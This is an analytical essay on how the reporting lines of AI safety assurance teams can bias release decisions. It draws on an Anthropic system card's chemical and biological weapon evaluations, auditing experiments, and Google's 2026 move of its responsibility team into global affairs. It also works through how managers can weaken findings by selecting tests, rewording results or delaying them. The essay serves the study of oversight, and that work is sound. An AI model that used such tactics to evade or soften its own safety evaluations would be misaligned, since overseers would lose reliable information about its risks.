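# Conflicts of interest when AI safety assurance reports to commercial or policy leadership

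## Safety assurance and what a reporting line controls

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to find out whether a new model is safe enough to release. This work, called safety assurance, involves testing the model for dangerous abilities, comparing the results with limits the company set beforehand, and reporting the findings, and how far to trust them, to whoever decides on the release. It is a different job from building the model or designing its safeguards, though one person may do some of each. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for people who audit their own employers, defines assurance as "Independent confirmation and confidence". Independence is hard to achieve inside a company because assurance staff are employees and have a manager.

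A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's pay, tasks, budget and promotion. At an AI developer, assurance staff may report up to the head of research, an executive responsible for sales and launches, or an executive who runs lobbying and government relations, often called global affairs. Some staff also have a dotted line, a secondary duty to keep another manager informed, though that manager usually has no say over their pay or promotion. The worry is that a manager who wants to launch a product or soften a law will end up with a more reassuring conclusion than the tests support.

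### From a weapons test to a release

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The *System Card* (2026) that accompanied the release describes the two thresholds Anthropic used to judge whether the model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind.

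Some of the tests are scored automatically. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable ability. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening, meeting all five criteria for only one pathogen in ten. For CB-2, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA data that it had already used to test 57 human specialists, and Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the American labour market.

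Other tests rely on people's opinions. Experts tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

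Several automated scores pointed towards danger, the experts' impressions pointed away from it, and with no formula for combining them, somebody had to decide which to believe. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but decided that it fell short of CB-2, mainly because the experts found that it rarely came up with new ideas, built on weak plans it should have challenged, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The company held this view "with some uncertainty". Its testers had mostly used an earlier variant without the usual safeguards, which lowered its confidence a little further, and it chose to restrict some biology research uses anyway. The reasoning is stated openly and may well be right.

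The finding then has to reach the people who decide. A system card covers one release, but every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a risk report on all its models. Each later system card explains what the new model changes in that report; the card for Mythos 5.1 updated a risk report from August. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, in-house experts draft the risk report as advice and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide any release plans that depend on it. These two executives therefore hold the stop authority, meaning the power to halt a release. The board and a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only if the case for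 going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its safety policy than most developers, but similar policies are common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, ten describe some form of oversight, and eight give conditions for halting a deployment.

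### Conflict, bias, fraud and disagreement

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest could improperly sway a judgement that others trust someone to make, whether or not it does. Suppose the manager who signs off the biology findings earns a bonus if the model launches on time. She has a conflict from the day she accepts those terms, even if the bonus never affects her judgement. If she reads a divided expert panel as reassuring because the launch is close, her judgement is biased, and she may not notice. If she changes a 0.87 to a 0.77, she commits fraud. As far as anyone can tell, the chemists who rated the same model so differently simply disagreed, which experts do even when they have no stake in the answer.

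Outsiders can often identify a conflict of interest from an organisation chart or a pay contract. Bias is much harder to see, because a biased judgement and an honest one can be worded identically. Rules about conflicts therefore usually address a person's situation rather than their motives. Anthropic, for example, requires that neither the outside reviewers of its risk reports nor "anyone above them in the reporting chain" have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Including the reporting chain implies that a boss's shareholding can matter even when the reviewer owns no shares. Anthropic's own experts could hardly pass the same test, since everyone above them works for Anthropic.

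A conflict of interest does not prove bias, though. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological misuse had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The reporter of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* judged this the most serious thing in the document, and a company that suppressed every awkward finding would have left it out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi credited the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, presuming it was not silently omitting the worst. Readers of the public version cannot test that presumption. METR could go somewhat further when it reviewed a section of the previous risk report, from February, because it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen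 questions.

### What a manager controls

A reporting line combines several powers that a company could give to different people, and each power affects a safety finding at a different point.

1. Hiring and dismissal. The manager picks the testers and can move or dismiss them, and so decides over time what kind of person does the work.
2. Pay and promotion. A tester who delays a launch may find out at the next review what the manager thought of it.
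3. Budget. Expert panels cost money. With three chemists, one score of 0 is a puzzle; with thirty, the company would know whether it was a fluke.
4. The choice of questions. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test because it doubts that the scores reflect real danger, and it may skip its most laborious trials for models that do not push the frontier. Both choices have a technical rationale. Someone who wanted fewer bad results could use the same power and give the same reasons.
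5. Access to information. Testers need the right version of the model, the training records and the time of the people who built it, and a manager can supply all this promptly or late.
6. Wording and publication. One variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, on the grounds that the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. That is a defensible reading, and also a choice of word with consequences. Redaction belongs here too. Anthropic allows it for legal compliance, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists.
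7. The route to the top. Somebody carries the finding to the chief executive and the board, and can shorten it on the way.

A dotted line usually provides a second route to the top and perhaps some access to information, but it doesn't change who controls pay, budget and dismissal. Anthropic weakens the seventh power in another way. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can choose who receives their report. At least one possible recipient is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's own chain, and a complaint about that officer also goes to a board member. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, which makes it harder for one manager to keep a finding quiet. But these arrangements help most once a finding exists, because a test that nobody funds produces no finding to escalate.

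### Three lines and three kinds of independence

The three lines model, a standard in other industries, divides risk work by role. Schuett (2022) explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the first line delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line gives the first line expert help, monitors it and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, checks for the board whether the whole arrangement works. In a bank, the loan officer who approves a mortgage is in the first line. The risk department, which caps such lending and questions exceptions, is in the second line. The auditor who later samples the files to see whether staff kept to the cap is in the third line. The chief risk officer heads the second line.

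The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Wide adoption is weak evidence that the model works, though, and he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also lists criticisms of the model. Critics say that second-line staff work too closely with the profit-seekers and can absorb their attitudes. They also say that these staff see what the first line chooses to show them and may not realise it, and that when several groups are in charge, each can assume another is handling the problem. Schuett sees these criticisms as reasons to apply the model well rather than to reject it.

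"Internal audit" is a confusing term here because it has two uses, which Schuett (2023) separates in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Loosely, it means any check that a company runs on itself, which would include most of the weapons tests on Mythos 5.1. In corporate governance, it means a team that is organisationally independent of senior management, reports directly to the board, and examines how well the company manages risk. Schuett concedes that senior managers can capture even this team.

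People who test models at an AI developer mostly do second-line work, which the Three Lines Model does little to protect. IIA-Australia (2026) places the first and second lines within the line-management structure and only internal audit outside it. The international institute reissued the model in July 2026, and its page for IIA's *Statements of Position* still uses the word "independent" only for the third line. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure, asks for "sufficient organizational separation" between the second line and the first, and supports the auditors' independence by having them report to the board. The model lets each company decide how much separation is sufficient and which executive should provide it, so an AI developer could follow it and still have its testers report to the head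 of sales.

NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, on the independent checking of software, repeats three kinds of independence from IEEE, the engineers' professional association: technical, managerial and financial. A bridge inspector, for example, has technical independence if she works out the load herself instead of just reading through the builder's calculation. She has managerial independence if she answers to a separate organisation and decides for herself which welds to X-ray, and when. She has financial independence if the builder cannot cut the budget for the X-rays.

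A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. On the RNA test of Mythos 5.1, Dyno had considerable technical independence because it held unpublished data and graded the answers itself. But Anthropic chose to include the test in the assessment and decided what the result meant. For employees, the reporting line determines managerial and financial independence almost by definition. Technical independence depends more on skill and access to the model, so a tester could keep her own methods under a hostile boss for quite a while, though the boss would still control which questions she worked on and her budget.

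### No manager without a stake

Every executive has an interest in the outcome of safety assurance, so choosing a different one for it to report to doesn't remove the conflict. Heads of research want capable models, and their own people built the one under test. Commercial leaders are judged on sales and launches, so every week of delay hurts them. Anthropic acknowledges this conflict, writing that its plans for reducing risk "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

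Policy leaders want favourable rules and a good reputation for the company. Their work may include getting a product approved, or keeping it free of restrictions, so that the company can sell it. They have an unusually direct interest in safety findings because some of the readers are officials they are trying to persuade. Anthropic's assessments, for example, also help it comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But an executive who wrongly tells a government that a model is safe loses credibility that is slow to return, which gives her a reason to want the truth, at least in private.

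A general counsel wants to limit liability, and so has a motive to hold back a product that might hurt someone, but also to avoid putting doubts in writing, because a claimant could later use a memo warning that a model may have crossed a threshold as evidence in court. A chief executive has all these goals at once. A separate head of safety is not neutral either. Her budget may grow with the danger she reports, and if her department also built the safeguards, she is evaluating her own work.

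Evidence that a head of policy or sales has a conflict of interest therefore shows very little by itself. The evidence has to show whether assurance is worse under policy or commercial leadership than it would be under research, legal, a separate safety executive or the board. It also has to show how the reporting line causes the harm. If the cause is control over pay, a company could have a board committee set the testers' pay and leave the reporting lines unchanged. If the cause is control over wording and publication, changing who sets pay would not fix the problem. Nor would adding a secondary reporting line to the chief executive, who might read every finding in full while the public and regulators read a milder version.

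## How a manager's goals can change a safety finding

A manager who wants a reassuring safety finding can usually get one without asking for it. Suppose a tester at an AI developer suspects that a new model would help an amateur make a weapon, and her manager has promised the sales team a launch date. She may tone down her finding because she fears for her job. He may choose easier tests, report only the most reassuring result, edit her wording or let her work run late. Both may also sincerely come to believe that the model is safe.

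### Pressure without an order

Fear for one's career is easiest to study among financial auditors, because the companies they audit hire and pay them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, report that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason not to write one. They concede that there is only indirect evidence that this makes audits worse. Still, an auditor who objects loses income and standing now, while one who goes along may be exposed later or never, and people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. A tester at an AI developer is, if anything, in a weaker position, because she has only one employer, while an audit firm that loses one client can keep the rest.

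A manager's goals can also influence which tests are run, and this influence is harder to trace. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and how the results are interpreted. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) go further and assert, without measuring it, that developers scope their internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible.

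Delay is just as easy to explain away, because everyone is busy near a launch. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers giving outside evaluators very little time. An employee can have the same problem when the people who built the model take two weeks to answer her questions. If her finding arrives the day after the launch, it has no effect on the decision to launch, even if it is accurate and complete.

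### What selection does to the odds

The damage from picking among results can be worked out. Assume that one new model in ten is unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe. The test catches 80 of those and passes 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 safe models and passes 855. So 875 models pass, of which 20 are unsafe:

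20 ÷ (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

One honest pass has therefore cut the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 2.3%.

Now suppose the manager commissions three independent tests of the same quality and reports only the best result. An unsafe model gets its pass unless all three tests catch it, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. On average 48.8 of the 100 unsafe models get through. A safe model fails only if all three tests wrongly flag it, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, so nearly all 900 pass:

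48.8 ÷ (48.8 + 899.9) ≈ 5.1%

The executive who reads the report sees a pass on a decent test and still thinks the risk is 2.3%. Nobody has told her anything false. But the manager also knows the results he left out, and if those are two failures, the model is unsafe about 86% of the time. Three honestly reported passes would have lowered the risk to about 0.1%. The more tests he can choose from, the less a reported pass lowers the risk. With ten to choose from, the risk is 9%, almost what it was before testing.

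This assumes the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is safe, knowing one test's result doesn't help us predict another's. Real tests often share questions or blind spots. If the three tests always agree, the manager has no choice of results and the risk stays at 2.3%, though the two extra tests wasted money. Tests can also complement one another, so that no unsafe model passes more than one. Each test then misses a different 20 unsafe models, so the manager can find a passing result for 60 of them, and the risk rises to about 6.3%. This is a problem because a careful team would try to design complementary tests.

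The same calculation applies to the other routes. In the table, the reworded result is a failure that the tester calls "inconclusive" and the executives treat as a pass. The weaker test still flags 5% of safe models.

| What happens | Unsafe models let through (of 100) | Safe models let through (of 900) | Chance that a released model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, honestly reported | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
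| Best of three independent tests | 48.8 | 899.9 | 5.1% |
| Best of three tests that always agree | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Best of three tests that never err together | 60 | 900 | 6.3% |
| One failure in four reworded | 40 | 866 | 4.4% |
| One weaker test that catches only 40% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| The result arrives after the launch | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of new models is dangerous. But with these figures, a manager who pays for a weaker test does more harm than one who hides two out of three results. A rule against suppressing results would not apply to the manager who pays for the weaker test, because he hides nothing.

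### Sincere self-serving judgement

In the cases so far, someone knew, or could have known, that a manager's goals were affecting the finding. Moore and his co-authors argued in 2006 that such cases are less common than what they call "moral seduction", in which pressure to slant a conclusion builds gradually on professionals who mostly do not notice it. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine other evidence more critically, and they can do so even when trying to be fair.

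Moore and colleagues give an example that runs over four years. In the first year, an auditor allows an accounting practice at the limit of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly past the limit, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. In the third, she endorses a clear breach and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, she and the client are hiding the breaches together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Safety assurance creates similar opportunities for gradual compromise, because each new model resembles the last and a generous reading of one set of tests becomes the precedent for the next.

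If the bias is unconscious, investigators who look for an incriminating email will usually find nothing. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on whether accounting firms' consulting work was biasing their audits, and the industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. An unconscious bias would leave no such evidence, which also makes the theory hard to refute from documents, so experiments are needed to test it.

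Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States read five ambiguous cases. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The eight-point difference is modest, but there was no real client, and the auditors had good reason to be careful because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen.

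In this experiment, whether the auditors judged the company's figures before or after working out their own made no detectable difference. Earlier research had suggested that people approve someone else's biased proposal more readily than they make one themselves. If so, a manager who wants a finding softened should get further by drafting "no significant risk" and asking the tester to sign it than by asking her to write it, but the auditors showed no such pattern.

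In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four on the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. Although all the agents had read the same documents, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents attributed only about $1 million of this $7.8 million gap to their roles. The sellers' agents said their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents said theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million.

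Some of these agents received a flat $9 and gained nothing by pleasing their side. Others shared in the outcome or hoped for further business. The kind of pay made no detectable difference to the private valuations, which suggests that testers could still adopt a manager's view even if the manager had no control over their bonuses. I would not put much weight on that result alone, because the experiment had only 56 agents in six groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Also, $3 is a weak incentive to think hard. A third experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew the people they worked for. Agents who never met them leaned $1.4 million towards their own side and the others leaned $3.5 million, but that difference could be due to chance.

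In the second and third experiments, agents argued for one side before they judged. Testers would be in a similar position if their manager ran government relations and asked them both to assess a model and to help draft the reassuring briefing for officials. Testers who only assess the model are in a less similar position, though they still answer to someone whose wishes they know. Moore and his co-authors argued in 2006 that people shift towards the views of a powerful audience when they know those views, and think more self-critically when they respect the audience's expertise and cannot guess its opinion. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's top leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

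### Splitting the job between opposed people

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason to separate tasks, an economic one that does not assume unconscious bias. In a simplified version of its model, a company plans a limited release and wants to know whether there are good reasons to widen it or to cancel it. Looking for each kind of reason takes an investigator $10,000 worth of effort and turns up solid evidence 30% of the time. The company cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus only when the evidence changes the plan.

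If one person does both searches and finds strong evidence on each side, the evidence cancels out, the plan stands, and she earns nothing. One search gives her a 30% chance of the bonus. Doing both raises that to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because she gets the bonus only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search therefore adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10,000 ÷ 0.12, or about $83,300, to cover its $10,000 cost. The company's expected payment is 42% of that, or $35,000.

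Now the company hires two people and pays one a bonus only if the company widens the release and the other only if it cancels the release. Each has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance of earning the bonus, so about $47,600 is enough, and the company gets the same evidence for an expected $10,000 each, or $20,000 in total. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would be large enough to persuade one person to do both searches. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper on the same problem, extends the argument to contracts that reward the information itself and again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

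A manager responsible for both sales and safety assurance is like a single investigator gathering evidence for both sides, because any evidence of danger he finds weakens his own department's case for launching. Giving each side its own advocate can help, but it has limits. An advocate has no reason to volunteer evidence that hurts her side, so the other side must be able to find it. That can be hard at an AI developer, where the people who built the model hold most of the records. Whoever hears the two sides must also be willing to decide either way, and a chief executive set on launching may not be.

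Advocates exaggerate as well. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a decision-maker who relies on an adviser known to be biased. The decision-maker learns over repeated decisions how accurate the advice is, which restrains the adviser somewhat. In AI safety, that learning would be slow because major model releases are few and a warning about a rare catastrophe may go untested for years. Someone paid to win the argument is also a poor judge of how far to trust a result. Opposing teams therefore make more sense for gathering evidence than for making the final judgement.

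### Changing who hires, pays and checks

Where someone can check a finding afterwards, it is possible to pay for accuracy directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat as part of a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Plants there hire and pay private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. About half the plants carried on in this way. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

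- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, they paid more to the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

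Under the old system, 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

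This is strong evidence that a checker's findings depend on the terms of the job. It does not show which term matters most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but everyone in the new system got it at the same time. An AI developer that changed only who pays its testers would be copying just one of the four terms, as would a common fund for outside evaluators of the kind Kalkar and colleagues discuss.

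Incentives worked well in Gujarat, while a reward for accuracy failed to remove the bias in the laboratory, probably because the two experiments dealt with different failures. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have made up some of their readings, which they could choose to stop doing. The agents valuing a company believed their figures, so they had no deliberate misreporting to correct. A pollution reading also leaves less room for interpretation than a valuation does. Safety assurance includes both kinds of work. A second team can rerun an automated virology test and compare scores, much as the engineers did. It cannot so easily check a judgement that a model falls short of replacing a world expert, so a manager's hopes can most easily influence judgements of that kind.

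### Telling people about the conflict

An easier response is to leave the reporting line alone and disclose it, so that readers can discount the findings. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. One person guessed what a jar was worth and earned more for a closer guess. An adviser, who had a better look at the jar, suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and the experimenters varied whether the guesser knew this. Guessers who knew did not discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 and the guesser to subtract only another $2, the guess ends up $2 further above the jar's true value.

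Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect their advice to be discounted and exaggerate to compensate, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Recipients struggle to correct for this because nobody knows how large the discount should be. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, adds that hearing a number pulls people's later estimates towards it, even when they know the number is worthless.

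Other evidence is more favorable to disclosure. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, but also that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. They also surveyed disclosure laws for doctors and found mixed results. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, while a federal law left average payments from drug companies about the same but concentrated them on fewer doctors. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. A safety team inside a company has only one client, and its errors are seldom obvious.

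An executive's ability to correct for a conflict of interest also depends on what the company discloses. She cannot calculate how much to adjust her estimate just from knowing that the head of sales oversees the testers. If she learns that he ran three independent tests and reported the best, she can raise her estimate from 2.3% to 5.1% or, better still, ask for the other two results.

### Reporting to the board

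Letting assurance staff bypass a conflicted manager, the obvious remedy, can lead them to report lower risk. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had 172 experienced internal auditors assess fraud risk and report either to management or directly to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts. Those reporting to the committee felt more personally threatened when they reported high risk, and gave lower risk ratings, than those reporting to management.

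Several explanations are plausible. A manager can quietly fix a problem that an auditor reports to him privately, but reporting the same problem to the board accuses him in front of the people who can dismiss him. He may still influence the auditor's pay and prospects afterwards. The committee may also have its own preferences, and Norman and colleagues conclude that it can itself threaten the auditors' independence. If it plainly hopes for a year without adverse findings, it is the kind of powerful audience with known views that Moore and his co-authors expected people to accommodate.

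One experiment on fraud cannot settle how testers of AI models would behave, and the lower ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since the auditors may have overstated the risk when reporting to management. Statistical studies of chief risk officers at banks examine the question in real organisations. Still, the experiment's result is evidence against a remedy that changes only who receives the report. If the manager still controls pay and dismissal, a tester who takes bad news to the board reaches more senior people but damages her relationship with her boss. She would run less risk if the board required every result on a fixed schedule, because reporting bad news would no longer be her choice.

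## Control over what is published and told to governments: Google and Meta

A head of sales mainly needs a reassuring finding before a launch, but an executive who runs lobbying may need one for years. Suppose a legislature is debating whether to make outside testing for biological risks compulsory, and a developer's lobbyists argue that voluntary testing is enough. In the same month, the developer's testers find that its new model gives amateurs real help with a known weapon, and that their earlier tests missed the same ability in the previous model. Even if the company holds back the new model and repairs the safeguards on the old one, the finding would still be a good argument for the bill. If one executive manages both the testers and the lobbyists, she decides how much of the finding legislators hear while her lobbyists are asking them to vote against the bill.

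Policy leadership therefore has a separate conflict of interest, because the unit that argues for lighter rules manages the people whose findings could justify stricter ones. A sales executive who softens a finding misleads the chief executive, who may then release a model she would have stopped. A policy executive can tell the chief executive everything and still mislead legislators and the public by controlling what the company publishes and tells governments, since they can seldom run the tests themselves. She also has reason to control the publication of research that no release depends on. A study of whether heavy chatbot use makes teenagers lonelier may never delay a launch, but a senator can read from it at a hearing.

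Policy leaders sometimes support regulation. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, published seven principles for regulating AI in June 2024 and endorsed five bills in Congress, according to the list of his posts in Google's *Kent Walker*. A large developer might welcome a strict law that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, and an alarming finding would then suit its lobbyists better than a reassuring one. Whether the executive wants stricter or lighter rules, he or she has a public position to defend, and the testers' findings could support or undermine it.

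### Publication, wording, timing and answers to officials

Selective reporting can mislead the public just as it can mislead an executive before a launch. Suppose a team completes ten studies of a chatbot's effects, and four find harm. Its managers publish five of the six reassuring studies and one of the four worrying ones. Readers then see harm in one of six studies, about 17%, when the share across all ten is 40%. Managers don't have to forbid publication of the other three, because extra review for awkward subjects will persuade some researchers to pick easier ones.

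In December 2020, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported, from internal communications and interviews with researchers, that Google had begun that year to ask its scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", such as software that infers people's race or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. These scientists did not work for the policy department, but policy staff still had a say over their papers. A company therefore gains little by ensuring that its testers don't report to a lobbyist if the lobbyist still reviews their drafts.

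Wording matters more in a report to a legislator than in one to a colleague, who can ask for the data. Both "The model gave novices substantial help with two steps of making a toxin" and "the model does well on some biology tasks, and safeguards are in place" could truthfully describe the same test. Timing can matter as much as wording. A full and frank report released in July comes too late to hurt the lobbyists' efforts to influence a June vote.

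The policy executive has the most discretion in conversations with governments. That discretion is limited where a law lists what a developer must send to a regulator, and lying to a regulator is dangerous. But officials also ask informal questions, hold consultations and invite companies to give briefings. An official who asks whether a model helps people make weapons may be told that experts disagree about how much, which can be true and still leave out a test result from last week.

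### Google's transfer of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, to become its chair. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026, for Reuters) reported that the two men told staff on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind for Google's corporate reporting structure. Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had each written to staff about the new leadership in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which did not mention the people who assess the models' risks.

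The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that those people, a group of about 90 known as the AI responsibility team, would also join the lobbyists in global affairs. Its reporter Erin Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) dates the move to early September.

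The team does two kinds of work that could put a policy executive in a difficult position. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, it tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Findings about weapons risks can hold up a release, while findings about chatbot use are more likely to end up in a debate about child protection or consumer law.

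Some members of the team objected, fearing that their research would become less independent and that they would be worse at spotting dangers. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to ask. Any move away from engineers has this drawback, whoever the new manager is. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down.

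Helen King, the DeepMind executive responsible for this work, gave the team assurances about access, computing and publication. Google denied that its safety work would suffer, saying that many of its teams work on AI safety and that grouping the responsibility teams was "strengthening their ability to inform safety" across its models and products. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary and so weak evidence, adds that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and that the safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay at DeepMind. If so, Google separated the people who measure certain dangers from many of those who try to reduce them.

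The email documents the move, and Google defended it in its statement. The staff's fears are predictions made before anyone had worked under the new arrangement, so they cannot show that global affairs has softened a finding. But they come from people who know how the work is done and which engineers they rely on. The refused transfers are harder to interpret. Google had an ordinary reason to refuse them, since a team could lose all its members if everyone who disliked a move could opt out. But a tester who cannot transfer within the company can only escape an unwelcome manager by resigning, which makes the manager's control over her pay and promotion matter more.

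King's assurances on access, computing and publication addressed the staff's main worries. Even if they are kept, the new managers could still decide promotions, dismissals and what to study next year. A right to publish also means little until the staff know who reads the draft first and how long that person may keep it. Google's record on an earlier promise gives some reason for caution. In May 2021 it announced that it would double its AI ethics research group to 200 people and increase the funding. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reports that some former members had seen little progress a year later.

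### The case for the move

Google could have left the team in DeepMind, but DeepMind had become less suited to it. Cai's sources describe a laboratory under pressure to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In April Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told hundreds of employees to move faster. By August Google had delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months because it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Hassabis had a reputation for resisting some projects that could have brought in revenue. Pichai gave Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, a different job, running Gemini's development and the Gemini app, and told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". A responsibility team that stayed in DeepMind would have answered, indirectly, to the executive whose main task was to ship a better model soon.

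Global affairs is further from that race. Walker does not have to explain a delayed Gemini release to Pichai, so he can more easily accept that a model needs another month of tests. He may also have a wider view. Gemini now produces answers in Google's search engine as well as in its own app, and a laboratory team might never learn of a danger that appears only when people use the model for medical searches. GASA's *Kent Walker*, a speaker's biography, lists content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and legal, risk and compliance matters among his responsibilities. Testers can therefore draw on compliance staff, who can insist that a product team answer a question, and on people who deal with regulators and know which evidence a regulator will want.

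Walker and Kavukcuoglu both report to Pichai, so a corporate president's seniority over the head of a laboratory is a smaller advantage than it seems. The number of managers between the testers and either man matters more, as does how many of those managers understand a virology test.

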